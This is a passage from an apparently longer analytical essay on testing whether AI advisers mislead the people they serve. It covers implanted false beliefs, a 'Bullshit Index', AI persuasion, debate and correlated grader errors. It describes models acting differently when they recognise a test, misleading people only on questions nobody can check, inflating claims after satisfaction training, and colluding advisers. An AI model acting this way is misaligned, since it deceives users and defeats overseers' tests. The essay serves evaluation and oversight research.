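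They also used probes, simple classifiers that learn to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement it is reading is true or false. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes on examples that included implanted claims. These probes identified most of the false claims and missed only the most plausible: all the invented events from after the model's training data ends and three of the five from before. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the claim, since the probe might be responding to some quirk of the artificial documents.

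A tester therefore has to check that the change worked before interpreting the result. If both copies recommend the home visits, the adviser may be ignoring the evidence, or the second copy may never have absorbed the unfavourable trials. She should ask each copy what the trials found, ask again after raising an objection, and run the comparison only if the two copies give different answers.

Null results may need careful wording. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models trained on documents that flag a claim as false can come to believe the claim. The effect appeared in every model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and labelling claims as fictional did not prevent it. A document that says "it is false that home visits reduce readmissions" might therefore strengthen the belief that they do. Reporting a null result is not quite the same as flagging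 a claim as false, but it would be safer to state what happened, for example that 20 per cent of patients returned to hospital in both groups.

The method also requires permission to train the adviser, which an outside tester may not have. Wang and colleagues advise caution about using the method outside research, partly because models that come to expect false training might trust people less. The tester should at least keep her copies away from real users, who would otherwise get advice based on trials that never happened.

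### One changed fact needs many others

Suppose the second copy has learned that the trials found no benefit, but still remembers that a national guideline recommends home visits because of those trials, and that several cities expanded their programmes after reading them. These memories conflict with what it has learned. The copy might trust the trials and decide that the guideline was a mistake, or trust the guideline and decide that it has the trials wrong. If it still gives the visits a probability of 0.6, that may only show how it resolved the conflict. The test would then measure how the adviser deals with an inconsistent world, when the official wanted to know what it would say in a consistent world where the trials had found no benefit.

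Altered documents have the same problem on a smaller scale. A report whose tables have been altered to show no benefit is still believable if its introduction describes a promising pilot study, but not if it cites a later review that praises the report's positive result.

Researchers write a detailed account before generating documents partly to deal with this. In Slocum and colleagues' gravity example, an inverse cube law would either change the length of the year or require something else to keep it the same, and the researchers have to specify which. For home visits, they would have to specify what the guideline recommended, what the cities did, and why the trials failed. There may be several good answers. Perhaps the nurses visited too late, or patients who needed hospital care went back to hospital anyway. The choice matters because the official's city might be able to fix the first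 problem but not the second. In deciding what to write, researchers therefore face Nozick's question about which alternative situation is closest.

Even a careful account may not change all the related beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared two small models. The one with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) changed its related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed unrelated ones. The one with 8 billion changed unrelated beliefs less, but didn't always update the related ones. Either error would distort the official's comparison.

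The method therefore works best on facts with few connections, such as a single recent trial in one city, and worst on the beliefs that shape most of an adviser's advice, because so much else depends on them. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they implanted only isolated factual claims, not large, connected systems of belief. A tester can't yet use this method to find out how the adviser would see home visits if public health research in general had gone differently.

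### Comparing the adviser's estimate with what it says

The tester can check whether the advice changes with the adviser's own estimate, without constructing a scenario in which the evidence is different. This tests only the step from the adviser's estimate to its message. Liang and colleagues measure this step with their Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth.

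For each statement, let p be the probability that the model privately gives to its being true, and let y be 1 if the model asserts it and 0 if the model denies it. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

The researchers obtain p by giving the model each statement as a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability it assigns to each answer. Here μ₁ is the average of p over the statements the model asserts, μ₀ is the average over those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of p, q is the share of statements the model asserts, and r is the correlation between its estimates and its claims. An index of 0 means the claims follow the estimates as closely as possible, and an index of 1 means there is no linear relation between them.

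Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser considers 100 programmes like the official's. It privately gives 50 of them a probability of 0.75 and the other 50 a probability of 0.125. If it tells people that the first 50 work and the others don't, the index is 0. If it also recommends 30 of the other 50, then μ₁ = 0.516, μ₀ = 0.125, σ = 0.3125 and q = 0.8, so r = (0.391 / 0.3125) × 0.4 = 0.5, and the index is 0.5.

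In the shopping experiments, training on human feedback raised the index by 0.285 (95 per cent interval 0.216 to 0.355). More than 80 per cent of the trained model's replies received the highest satisfaction rating. Liang and colleagues found that the models' estimates had not become much worse, but that the models mainly reported them less reliably. The extra positive claims were most frequent where the estimate was low.

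The index can miss several problems. It uses the absolute value of r, so an adviser that always asserted the opposite of what it thought would score a perfect 0, and the tester also has to check the sign. An adviser that never read the trial can also score 0 by faithfully reporting a bad estimate. The index can miss paltering too, because it covers only explicit claims. In the same experiments, paltering became much more common after the training and nearly twice as harmful to the customers' choices.

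The index also needs cases that differ. An adviser that recommends every programme is clearly failing, but it has no index because there are no denials to average. An honest adviser also has no index if every programme in the test is bad. Liang and colleagues report high indices, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but they calculated these only from scenarios in which the true information was negative, and correlations are often weak when there is so little variation. The indices also don't match the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, for which the formula would give 0.52 and 0.87. They would match if the correlations were ten times smaller. The comparison before and after training is better evidence, but it comes from small, old models, so it shows what this kind of training can do and not what a current adviser does.

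The private estimate is also just an answer from the model, in a different format. An adviser trained to promote home visits everywhere might promote them in multiple-choice questions too, and the index would then not detect the problem. Probes offer a way around this, but the prompt can affect them too. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, convincing instructions alone made ordinary probes classify false claims as true.

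The index is most useful alongside altered documents, because a tester with both can distinguish an adviser that missed or rejected the trial's findings from one that accepted them and still recommended the visits.

### When the adviser recognises the test

All these procedures assume that the adviser would behave the same way with a real official. But language models can sometimes recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do. A made-up city, a suspiciously tidy trial report, a request for an exact probability or a reversed result in a famous study could each reveal the test.

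Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an adviser moves by 0.15 when the trial is reversed in a real conversation, but by the full 0.625 whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 60 per cent of the test prompts, the measured effect will be 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.435, and the adviser will fail. If it recognises 90 per cent, the measured effect will be 0.578, which is within 0.05 of the warranted change. With enough pairs the adviser will then pass, even though it passes on less than a quarter of the warranted change to real officials.

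The tester therefore needs to measure how often her own adviser recognises her own prompts as tests, since a rate from other prompts may not apply. She can mix the test prompts with real requests, show each one to a fresh run of the same model, and ask whether it is a test. She also has to count how often the model calls a real request a test, because a model that called everything a test would recognise every test. An adviser may recognise a test without admitting it, so a low rate is only weak evidence that the tests go unrecognised.

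A related worry is that trained copies might detect or reverse the changes to their beliefs. Slocum and colleagues report some evidence that implanted beliefs persist even when a model knows about the method, but they note that a sufficiently capable model might use leftover traces of the training to identify its false beliefs. Wang and colleagues say their experiments don't rule out more advanced models recovering their original beliefs.

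If the recognition rate is high, a pass mainly shows how the adviser behaves when it thinks someone is checking. A failure is usually more informative, because an adviser that had spotted the test would have had the chance to do better. The most promising remedy is to build test prompts from real ones. With permission, a tester can take questions that officials have asked, along with the documents they attached, and change only the result of one little-known trial.

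## Running the test on an adviser far more persuasive than its listeners

AI systems already persuade people better than human experts do, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and others released in June 2026 and have since extended, covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and had three weeks' notice. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a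 control group did, and those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more than the control group.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Listeners were bad at noticing inaccuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's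 claims that were false.

These effects are modest. The AI moved people by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Among those the researchers asked again, typically ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. No one has built an adviser that could talk the official into any view of the home visits. But if someone did, a test that works only on weak persuaders would be of little use, so we should consider what the two swaps would show with such an adviser.

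### When every framing is decisive

Suppose the official's adviser knows thousands of facts about home visits and, whatever the trial found, can bring her to any credence from 0.1 to 0.9 by choosing which of them to mention. Suppose too that it uses this ability well, bringing her to 0.9 when it judges that the visits probably work and to 0.1 otherwise.

These credences would be right if the trial were larger than before and found a benefit 90 per cent of the time when a programme works and 10 per cent when it does not. Someone who starts at 0.5 should then end at 0.9 after a favourable result and 0.1 after an unfavourable one, so the warranted change from one result to the other is 0.8.

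| Adviser's aim | Official's credence, trial found a benefit | Official's credence, trial found none | Evidence effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her what the evidence supports | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Get the visits funded | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Get the visits rejected | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The top row shows the adviser's actual aim. There, the evidence effect is exactly right, so the adviser passes the evidence swap. The aim swap compares the other two rows. Given the same trial result, the official ends at 0.9 or 0.1 depending on what the adviser wants, so the aim effect is 0.8 and the adviser fails the aim swap.

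The official's belief follows the trial only because the adviser's policy follows it. On her own reasoning, she would have accepted the opposite conclusion just as readily. Asking whether she can state and check her reasons revealed the problem with the adviser that implanted beliefs directly, but it doesn't help here, because she can repeat what she heard, look it up, and find that all of it is true.

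A perfectly rational listener would not be in this position if she knew what the adviser could do. She would realise that it could have found convincing true statements for either side, so hearing some is no evidence for either. She would learn only from which side it argued for, not from how good its arguments were, and how much she learned would depend on its aim. If she is 90 per cent sure that it tells people what the evidence supports, and otherwise suspects that it promotes home visits regardless, then after hearing it argue for the visits, her confidence in them should be 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.19), or about 0.83. If she is only 50 per cent sure, it should be about 0.63.

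The example therefore needs a listener who does not take into account how the adviser selects facts. This assumption is realistic, since warning people about an AI's persuasive purpose did not detectably protect them in *Just the Facts*. But it also means that persuasiveness depends on the listener as well as the adviser. The same adviser could determine the official's decision but be harmless to an expert in hospital discharge.

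### What the adviser would do and what it could do

The aim effect of 0.8 assumes that the tester can give the adviser another aim, and the result depends on how she tries. If she only instructs it to get the visits rejected, it may refuse and go on telling the official what the trial supports. The official's credences are then 0.9 and 0.1 under either instruction, and the aim effect is zero. If the tester retrains the adviser until it complies, the aim effect is 0.8, but she is then testing what something with the adviser's abilities could do rather than what this adviser would do under pressure.

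People who disagree about whether the adviser's influence is legitimate may be disagreeing about whether to judge the adviser by what it would do or by what it could do. On the would-do view, an adviser that reliably tells people what the evidence supports influences them legitimately, however persuasive it is. On the could-do view, which underlies Armstrong's criterion, nobody should have that much control over another person's beliefs, however they use it.

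The best argument for the would-do view is that the power to mislead comes with knowledge. A surgeon could probably talk most of her patients into or out of an operation by choosing which true facts to mention, because she knows far more than they do. If that made her advice illegitimate, people could take legitimate advice only from those who know little more than they do. Under the could-do view, honest and dishonest advisers of equal ability also get the same mark, so nobody has a reason to build the honest one.

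The best argument for the could-do view is that the official's protection would otherwise rest entirely on the adviser's aim, which she cannot see or control. That aim could change with the adviser's next update, or with an instruction from the company that runs it, and every official who uses it would be misled in the same direction on the same day. When a surgeon becomes dishonest, other surgeons do not change with her, so her patients can still ask one of them. The would-do view also relies on tests of conduct, and an adviser able to convince the official of anything might well be able to convince a tester that it behaves well.

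An adviser this persuasive cannot pass a could-do test by itself, because the test forbids the ability to move the official from 0.1 to 0.9. Even ordinary people would fail a strict version. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, untrained online workers moved listeners by 4.7 points. If they could have moved them equally far in the other direction, their aim effect would have been about 9 points, nearly twice the 5-point tolerance suggested earlier. For the debaters, it would have been nearly 17 points.

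A workable could-do standard has to be relative, for instance that an adviser must be no more persuasive than a skilled human. The AI met something like this standard when the researchers slowed it down, since its effect was then within 2 points of the coached debaters'. But listeners' ratings of how much they had learned also fell, by about 12 points out of 100. An official who gets 50 words every minute and a half will likewise get a poorer explanation of the trial. A word limit also may not restrain a future adviser that is more persuasive because it chooses those 50 words better.

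The could-do view makes more sense as a standard for the whole arrangement than for the adviser alone. Whether the adviser misled the official depends on what it did and would have done. But when the city decides whether to let officials rely on the adviser, it should also consider what would happen if the adviser's aim changed. The city can influence that by limiting the adviser, checking its advice, or also consulting someone else.

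### Copies with different evidence

A tester can still use altered trial reports to learn what a very persuasive adviser would do, because she compares what it writes before any listener reads it. The adviser in the example would rightly pass.

To find out how much the official's own reasoning contributes, the tester gives listeners the trial report to read, then has a copy of the adviser argue against what the report supports, using only true statements. Suppose the trial found no benefit, and listeners who only read the report put the probability of a benefit at 0.15. If listeners who also talk to the copy put it at 0.25, their beliefs still depend mostly on their own reading. If they put it at 0.9, the adviser can override their reading, and any agreement between their beliefs and the trial depends on the adviser's goodwill.

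This needs real listeners and exposes them to a strong persuader with a bad goal. The harmless questions suggested earlier for delayed measurements would also work here. But an adviser that is decisive about the lengths of old bridges might not be decisive about something people care about, or vice versa.

### Measuring the trend as persuaders get stronger

If the most persuasive adviser is too dangerous to test or doesn't exist yet, a tester can measure a series of weaker ones and look at the trend. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get such a series from one model. The model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and a second model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade. The adviser became more persuasive as the number of versions increased.

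The questions were about science-fiction stories that the advisers could read and the listeners, language models acting as judges, could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. When a single adviser argued for one of them, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate, because the advisers arguing for wrong answers gained more from the extra selection. The end of this trend can be worked out without measurement, since an adviser that always wins and argues for the right answer half the time leaves its judges right half the time. Khan and colleagues included that point when they fitted their line.

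Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tried had an effect of 15.9 points on human listeners, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The combination produced 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 6, and 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate.

It is hard to say how far such a trend extends. In the 2026 experiments, tripling the number of claims was associated with about 4 more points of persuasion. At that rate, an AI that starts with 37 claims and a 14-point effect would need tens of thousands of claims in one conversation to move the average listener from 0.5 to 0.9. This estimate is very rough, but it suggests that making an AI talk more will not be enough to produce a decisive adviser. If one appears, it will probably rely on something that contributes little to the present figures, so extrapolating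 from them would not predict it.

The trend is more useful for comparing successive versions of one adviser. Suppose a tester runs the same questions on each version, and the aim effect rises from 10 points to 15 to 22 while the evidence effect stays the same. She then has a reason to stop the next release, however the trend continues.

### Two advisers with opposed aims

Another approach is to give the official a second, equally able adviser that argues against the first. Courts rely on something similar, and economists have worked out when it should succeed. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It considers cases where the information they provide can be verified.

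Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between advisers. Suppose the official knows that the trial exists and that her adviser wants the visits funded. If the adviser doesn't mention the result, she can infer that it was bad, since the adviser would have mentioned a good one. If she doesn't know about the trial, she can infer nothing from the silence. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for decision-makers who lack such knowledge either. Two advisers might both want the visits funded, for different reasons, and both leave the trial out.

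They make an exception for parties whose interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica, who devised the prosecutor example, restate the condition in their work on competition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. If one adviser supports the visits and another opposes them, the first reports a favourable trial and the second reports an unfavourable one. Neither can then lead the official to any conclusion it likes by leaving out evidence. Two such advisers together might therefore pass a could-do test that each would fail alone.

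Under the theory, the official sees the facts, but she still has to weigh them, and two brilliant accounts of them might leave her no better off. Experiments on AI debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides, show how well listeners weigh competing arguments.

In the experiment with science-fiction stories, human judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent with a single adviser and 88 per cent with two opposed advisers. More persuasive debaters also made the model judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who fears a very persuasive adviser. But the official has no text that settles her question, while in the experiment the answer was always in the story and the debaters could quote passages that software then marked as genuine.

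Gains were smaller in later experiments without a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. They phrased the questions so that about half the judges would begin with the wrong belief. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Talking to a single adviser, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer, left accuracy about the same (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). However, the debate judges started about ten points lower and so had more room to improve, and their final accuracy was not far above guessing.

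Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which they describe as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data give no real support for a transfer.

Debate seems to help most when the judge checks the debaters' claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models on coding and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged. Debate worked better than a single adviser in three pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge treated its criticisms as claims to verify. In the other two, debate made no difference, and the judge verified far less when a critic was present. An official might also check less, assuming that the opponent would have caught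 any mistake.

Two advisers built from the same model may not be evenly matched. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. Having the advisers swap sides would not remove this advantage, because it goes to whichever one argues for the model's view. This helps the official when that view is right, but when it is wrong, the adviser assigned the correct position shares the error and argues less persuasively. In the same experiments, the second speaker had an advantage when debaters took turns, so the tester should have the advisers write simultaneously or vary the order.

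The advisers might also cooperate with each other. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, points out that a second AI exposes a lie only if it is motivated and able to, and that AIs with different goals might still collude. If neither adviser mentions a retracted trial, the official is no more likely to hear about it than she was with one adviser. A tester can check for this by planting a fact that hurts one adviser's case and seeing whether the other uses it.

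### Simulated listeners

With a language model in the official's place, a tester could have the same listener hear every version of the advice fresh, which is impossible with people, and see how each swap changes the listener's belief. She could also run thousands of conversations without misleading anyone, and make the listener as weak as she liked compared with the adviser.

The debate experiments suggest that such listeners are poor substitutes. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to models as well as people, and the models mostly did not show the gain that people did. In one comparison, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, from 85 to 90 per cent and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85 to 79, though the fall could be chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they were not in the official's position.

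Making a model weaker doesn't make it more like a person. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study that used AI judges to train other models, weakened a judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge benefited from an extra round of debate, which a normal judge had not needed. It was also much less reliable than the normal judge when both saw the shorter debate. An official who knows little about home visits can still think for as long as she likes, so a result for the weakened judge may not apply to her.

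Simulated listeners are still useful for finding faults. If an adviser with a hidden aim moves a hundred simulated officials to 0.9 on an unfavourable trial, a tester has good reason to test the adviser on people. She learns much less if it moves none of them.

### From checkable to uncheckable questions

Researchers have tried almost all of these methods only on questions with known answers. The stories contained the answers, software could verify the code, and Carro and colleagues wrote true and false statements for every topic. People most want advice on questions whose answers nobody can look up, and an adviser that behaves well on checkable questions may not behave well on those.

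Track records have the same limit. Suppose an adviser has answered 300 questions that later events settled, and misled nobody on any of them. If the next question resembles those 300, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the chance of being misled on it is below 1 per cent. As with the oracle, the official can learn little from this about effects twenty years away. An adviser that misled people only where nobody would find out would have the same record as one that never misled anyone.

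Training could lead an adviser to draw this line without anyone intending it. People who rate a model's answers can mark it down for errors they can detect, but on other questions they can reward only what sounds convincing. Training on customer satisfaction had a similar effect on the shopping assistants described earlier, making them far more likely to claim that a product had a feature when they had no information about it.

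There are also reasons to expect some carry-over. The same model answers both kinds of question, and its habits, such as mentioning unfavourable trials, may apply to both. If an adviser can't tell which questions someone will check, it can't treat those questions differently.

A tester can use that last point by hiding which questions are checkable. Suppose she collects 200 questions that look unanswerable but secretly has the answers to 60, perhaps from finished trials that haven't been published. If those 60 are a random sample and the adviser misleads nobody on any of them, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it would mislead on fewer than 5 per cent of the whole set. This inference fails if the adviser can guess which questions she can check, which is the problem of recognising tests again. It also covers only the kinds of question in the sample, which can't include questions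 about effects twenty years ahead because nobody has those answers yet.

She can learn a little more by sorting questions by how long they take to settle. If the adviser's aim effect is 2 points on questions settled within a month, 6 on those that take a year and 11 on those that take five, she should expect a larger effect on the official's question. If it is 2 points throughout, that is some evidence that the result carries over, although the longest questions will take years to score and the adviser will have changed by then.

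### Listeners who defer anyway

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will believe a very capable adviser because doing so benefits them. The adviser will have been right many times, including when they doubted it, and those who insist on checking will fall behind those who don't. On this view, it is wrong to picture the adviser as a salesman who can argue for anything, as the discussion has so far. An adviser that wanted to mislead people who already trust it would hardly need to persuade them. It could include a false conclusion among true ones, or leave out some of the evidence.

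Suppose the adviser gives the official 1,000 recommendations a year, and one of them is deliberately misleading. If checking a recommendation takes half a day, checking them all would take 500 days. If she checks 50 at random, she has a 5 per cent chance of finding the misleading one. Unless that one could do enormous harm, she would be sensible not to check any. The adviser could still make the aim effect on that recommendation arbitrarily large, without any skill in argument.

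Jones and colleagues found that people reach this state quickly. In their first experiment, the assistant that had been right in all four earlier conversations sometimes argued for a falsehood in the fifth, on a question the student was unsure about. It persuaded 96 per cent of the 24 students who heard a falsehood. The 67 per cent success rate reported earlier comes from a later experiment, in which a reliable assistant tried to talk people out of correct answers they had given with about 95 per cent confidence.

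They also compared GPT-5, another OpenAI model, with human advisers. GPT-5's success rate in the final conversation rose from 55 per cent with a mixed record to 90 per cent with a perfect one. The humans' rate rose from 45 to 51 per cent, which could easily be chance. Trust in the AI also started high. In the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a record, the AI persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it, and the humans persuaded 50 per cent.

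These were short conversations about puzzles, and nobody lost anything by being wrong. An official with a budget to defend might be more careful. People also adjust how much they defer when they see an adviser's errors, as the feedback experiments showed, but they can't see errors on questions they can't check. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay written when GPT-3 was a leading model, describes how an assistant could earn people's trust on everyday matters where they know the truth, and then become their main source on matters where they don't.

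The same essay notes that such an assistant can keep influencing people without changing their minds permanently, as long as they still trust it and come back before the effect wears off. The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months therefore does little to protect an official who consults her adviser every morning.

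## Whose reading of the evidence sets the standard

Scoring an evidence swap requires someone to set a figure for the warranted change. The official's 0.625 assumed even starting odds and particular error rates, and someone who disputed either would have set a different figure. The adviser may know more than anyone else about home visits, but it also has the most to gain from choosing the figure.

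### Two advisers who agree about the trial

Suppose the official can consult either of two advisers. The hopeful adviser starts with odds of 9 to 1 that home visits work, and the doubtful one starts with odds of 1 to 9. Both multiply their odds by three after a favourable trial and divide them by three after an unfavourable one. (This is the correct update if trials find a benefit 75 per cent of the time when a programme works and 25 per cent of the time when it does not.) Both are honest, neither changes its account when someone gives it a different aim, and listeners adopt the view of whichever adviser they consult.

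| Starting odds | Credence, trial found a benefit | Credence, trial found none | Difference in credence | Ratio of the two odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 (hopeful adviser) | 0.964 | 0.75 | 0.214 | 9 |
| 1 to 1 (undecided tester) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 1 to 9 (doubtful adviser) | 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.214 | 9 |

Each adviser has an evidence effect of 0.214, which is what Bayes' rule requires from its starting point, and an aim effect of zero. Both therefore pass the graded test, even though their listeners reach opposite conclusions. They fail the yes-or-no test because no listener crosses 0.5.

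The graded test measures how an adviser responds to new evidence but not the adviser's starting point, which matters more here. With the same trial result, the official's credence is 0.714 lower if she consults the doubtful adviser instead of the hopeful one. That difference is more than three times the effect of reversing the trial result.

A tester who starts at even odds would set the warranted change at 0.50 and fail both advisers for moving too little. That seems unfair, since neither ignored any evidence, and the same evidence changes a person's probability less when they are already fairly sure. She can avoid this problem by scoring changes in odds instead of probabilities. In every row, the odds after a favourable trial are nine times the odds after an unfavourable one, so people with different starting points can accept the same standard. But an adviser that started at a million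 to one for no reason would also get full marks if its odds differed by that factor.

More evidence would narrow the gap, but the official has to settle the budget with only one trial. After four more favourable trials, the doubtful adviser would reach 0.964, the figure the hopeful adviser reached after one.

### Three places where a worldview enters

Starting credences are the most visible part of an adviser's worldview, and they sometimes rest on evidence rather than prejudice. The hopeful adviser may know of two earlier trials of the same quality, both favourable, which would move anyone from even odds to 9 to 1. The doubtful adviser may have noticed that only about one in ten programmes of this kind succeeds. The tester can ask each adviser what evidence its starting odds rest on, then include that evidence in the swap. Whatever the evidence doesn't explain, such as a general optimism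 about simple remedies, is harder to test.

A worldview also affects how much weight an adviser gives to different kinds of evidence. Suppose the trial found no benefit, but nurses and patients praised the visits in interviews. Two advisers start at even odds that the visits help. The first lets a trial shift the odds by a factor of five and a set of interviews by a factor of two, while the second does the reverse. If we treat the two sources as independent, the first ends at a probability of 0.286 and the second at 0.714. Had the trial been favourable, both would have ended at 0.909. Changing the trial result therefore moves the first adviser by 0.623 and the second by 0.195. In odds, the factors are 25 and 4, so scoring in odds does not give a common standard this time. A tester who trusts trials will conclude that the second adviser neglects evidence, and one who trusts interviews will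 conclude that the first is too easily swayed by a single study.

The hardest influence to detect is an adviser's choice of questions and concepts. Suppose the official asks whether the home visits are worthwhile. One adviser discusses readmissions, and another discusses whether patients can keep living at home. Each may follow the evidence perfectly on its own question. If the tester scores them on the claim "home visits reduce readmissions", she has already sided with the first adviser. She could also ask listeners afterwards which question they think the decision depends on, and check whether their answers vary with the adviser they heard.

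Some of these choices are visible in the text. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used language models as judges to check each answer for four ways of favouring a side: treating one position as the only defensible one, hedging one side more than the other, omitting one side's facts, and making moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. To apply these labels, a judge must rely on its own assessment of which positions are defensible and which facts matter.

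People who share the same values can still differ in their causal models, their forecasts and their ideas of what intelligence and control are. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared what optimists and pessimists about AI risk said on a popular podcast. It found that they differed mainly in these three ways and that the conflict was not primarily moral.

### When the adviser, or a model like it, grades the test

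Suppose the tester finds the trial literature too technical and asks the hopeful adviser to calculate the warranted change. The adviser starts from its own odds, answers 0.214, and passes. Checking each credence separately would normally expose a constant error, but it doesn't here because the adviser also supplies the credences treated as correct, 0.964 and 0.75. The doubtful adviser would grade the hopeful adviser's listeners as too confident by 0.714.

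Using a different model as the grader may change less than one would expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. On another with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

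Kim and colleagues then used some models to mark others. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge that shares an error with the model it is marking counts the error as correct. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks down a right answer when it gets the question wrong itself. When the model being marked is a very knowledgeable adviser, a similar judge will miss the mistakes they share, and a weaker judge will mark down correct answers on questions it gets wrong.

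*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the marks that nine judge models gave to other models with how similar their answers were, after allowing for each model's accuracy. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 per cent to 41. Models' mistakes also became more similar as the models became more capable.

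The models in both studies are old, and the researchers could see the inflation only because the questions had answer keys. Nobody has an answer key for the warranted change on home visits. If the adviser and the grader agree about it, they may have reasoned independently or share something from training. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that agreement alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

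*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes further, arguing that when one language model's output decides how much to trust another's, the justification is circular, and that using a stronger grader does not fix this. That seems too strong if the grader has information the adviser lacks, such as the hospital's records, or makes different mistakes. But the argument is sound against a grader that only reads the adviser's case and finds it convincing.

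*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a four-level certificate for individual recommendations when nobody knows the right answer. The certificate is based on a language model's answers to varied versions of the same decision, posed in separate sessions. The same recommendation can receive different certificates depending on which model answers.

A tester can reduce the effect of the grader's worldview by giving the grader less to decide. She can calculate the warranted change herself from the trial's published error rates and starting odds she discloses, and use the grader only to record what the adviser claimed. The grader's worldview can still affect how it reads an ambiguous sentence, but not the standard the adviser is judged against.

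### Should the test favour the correct worldview?

One reply is that a good test should favour some worldviews. An adviser that accepts the germ theory of disease should do better on questions about infection than one that blames bad air. Similarly, if nine in ten programmes like this one work, listeners who adopt the hopeful adviser's odds will be right more often than those who start at even odds, and a test that marks the adviser down for this penalises knowledge.

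The reply is right, but a tester can act on it only if she can find out which worldview is correct. This is hard when all the arguments for the adviser's worldview come from the adviser.

The philosopher William Alston analysed this difficulty in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Suppose someone wants to show that her senses are reliable. She lists many beliefs she has formed by perception, such as that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and checks each one by looking again. Nearly all turn out to be true, so she concludes that her senses are reliable. But she relies on her senses to establish each premise, and a photograph would not help, because someone has to look at it. Alston called this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary logical circularity, in which the conclusion is among the premises. He called a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise good argument for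 its reliability must use premises drawn from that source.

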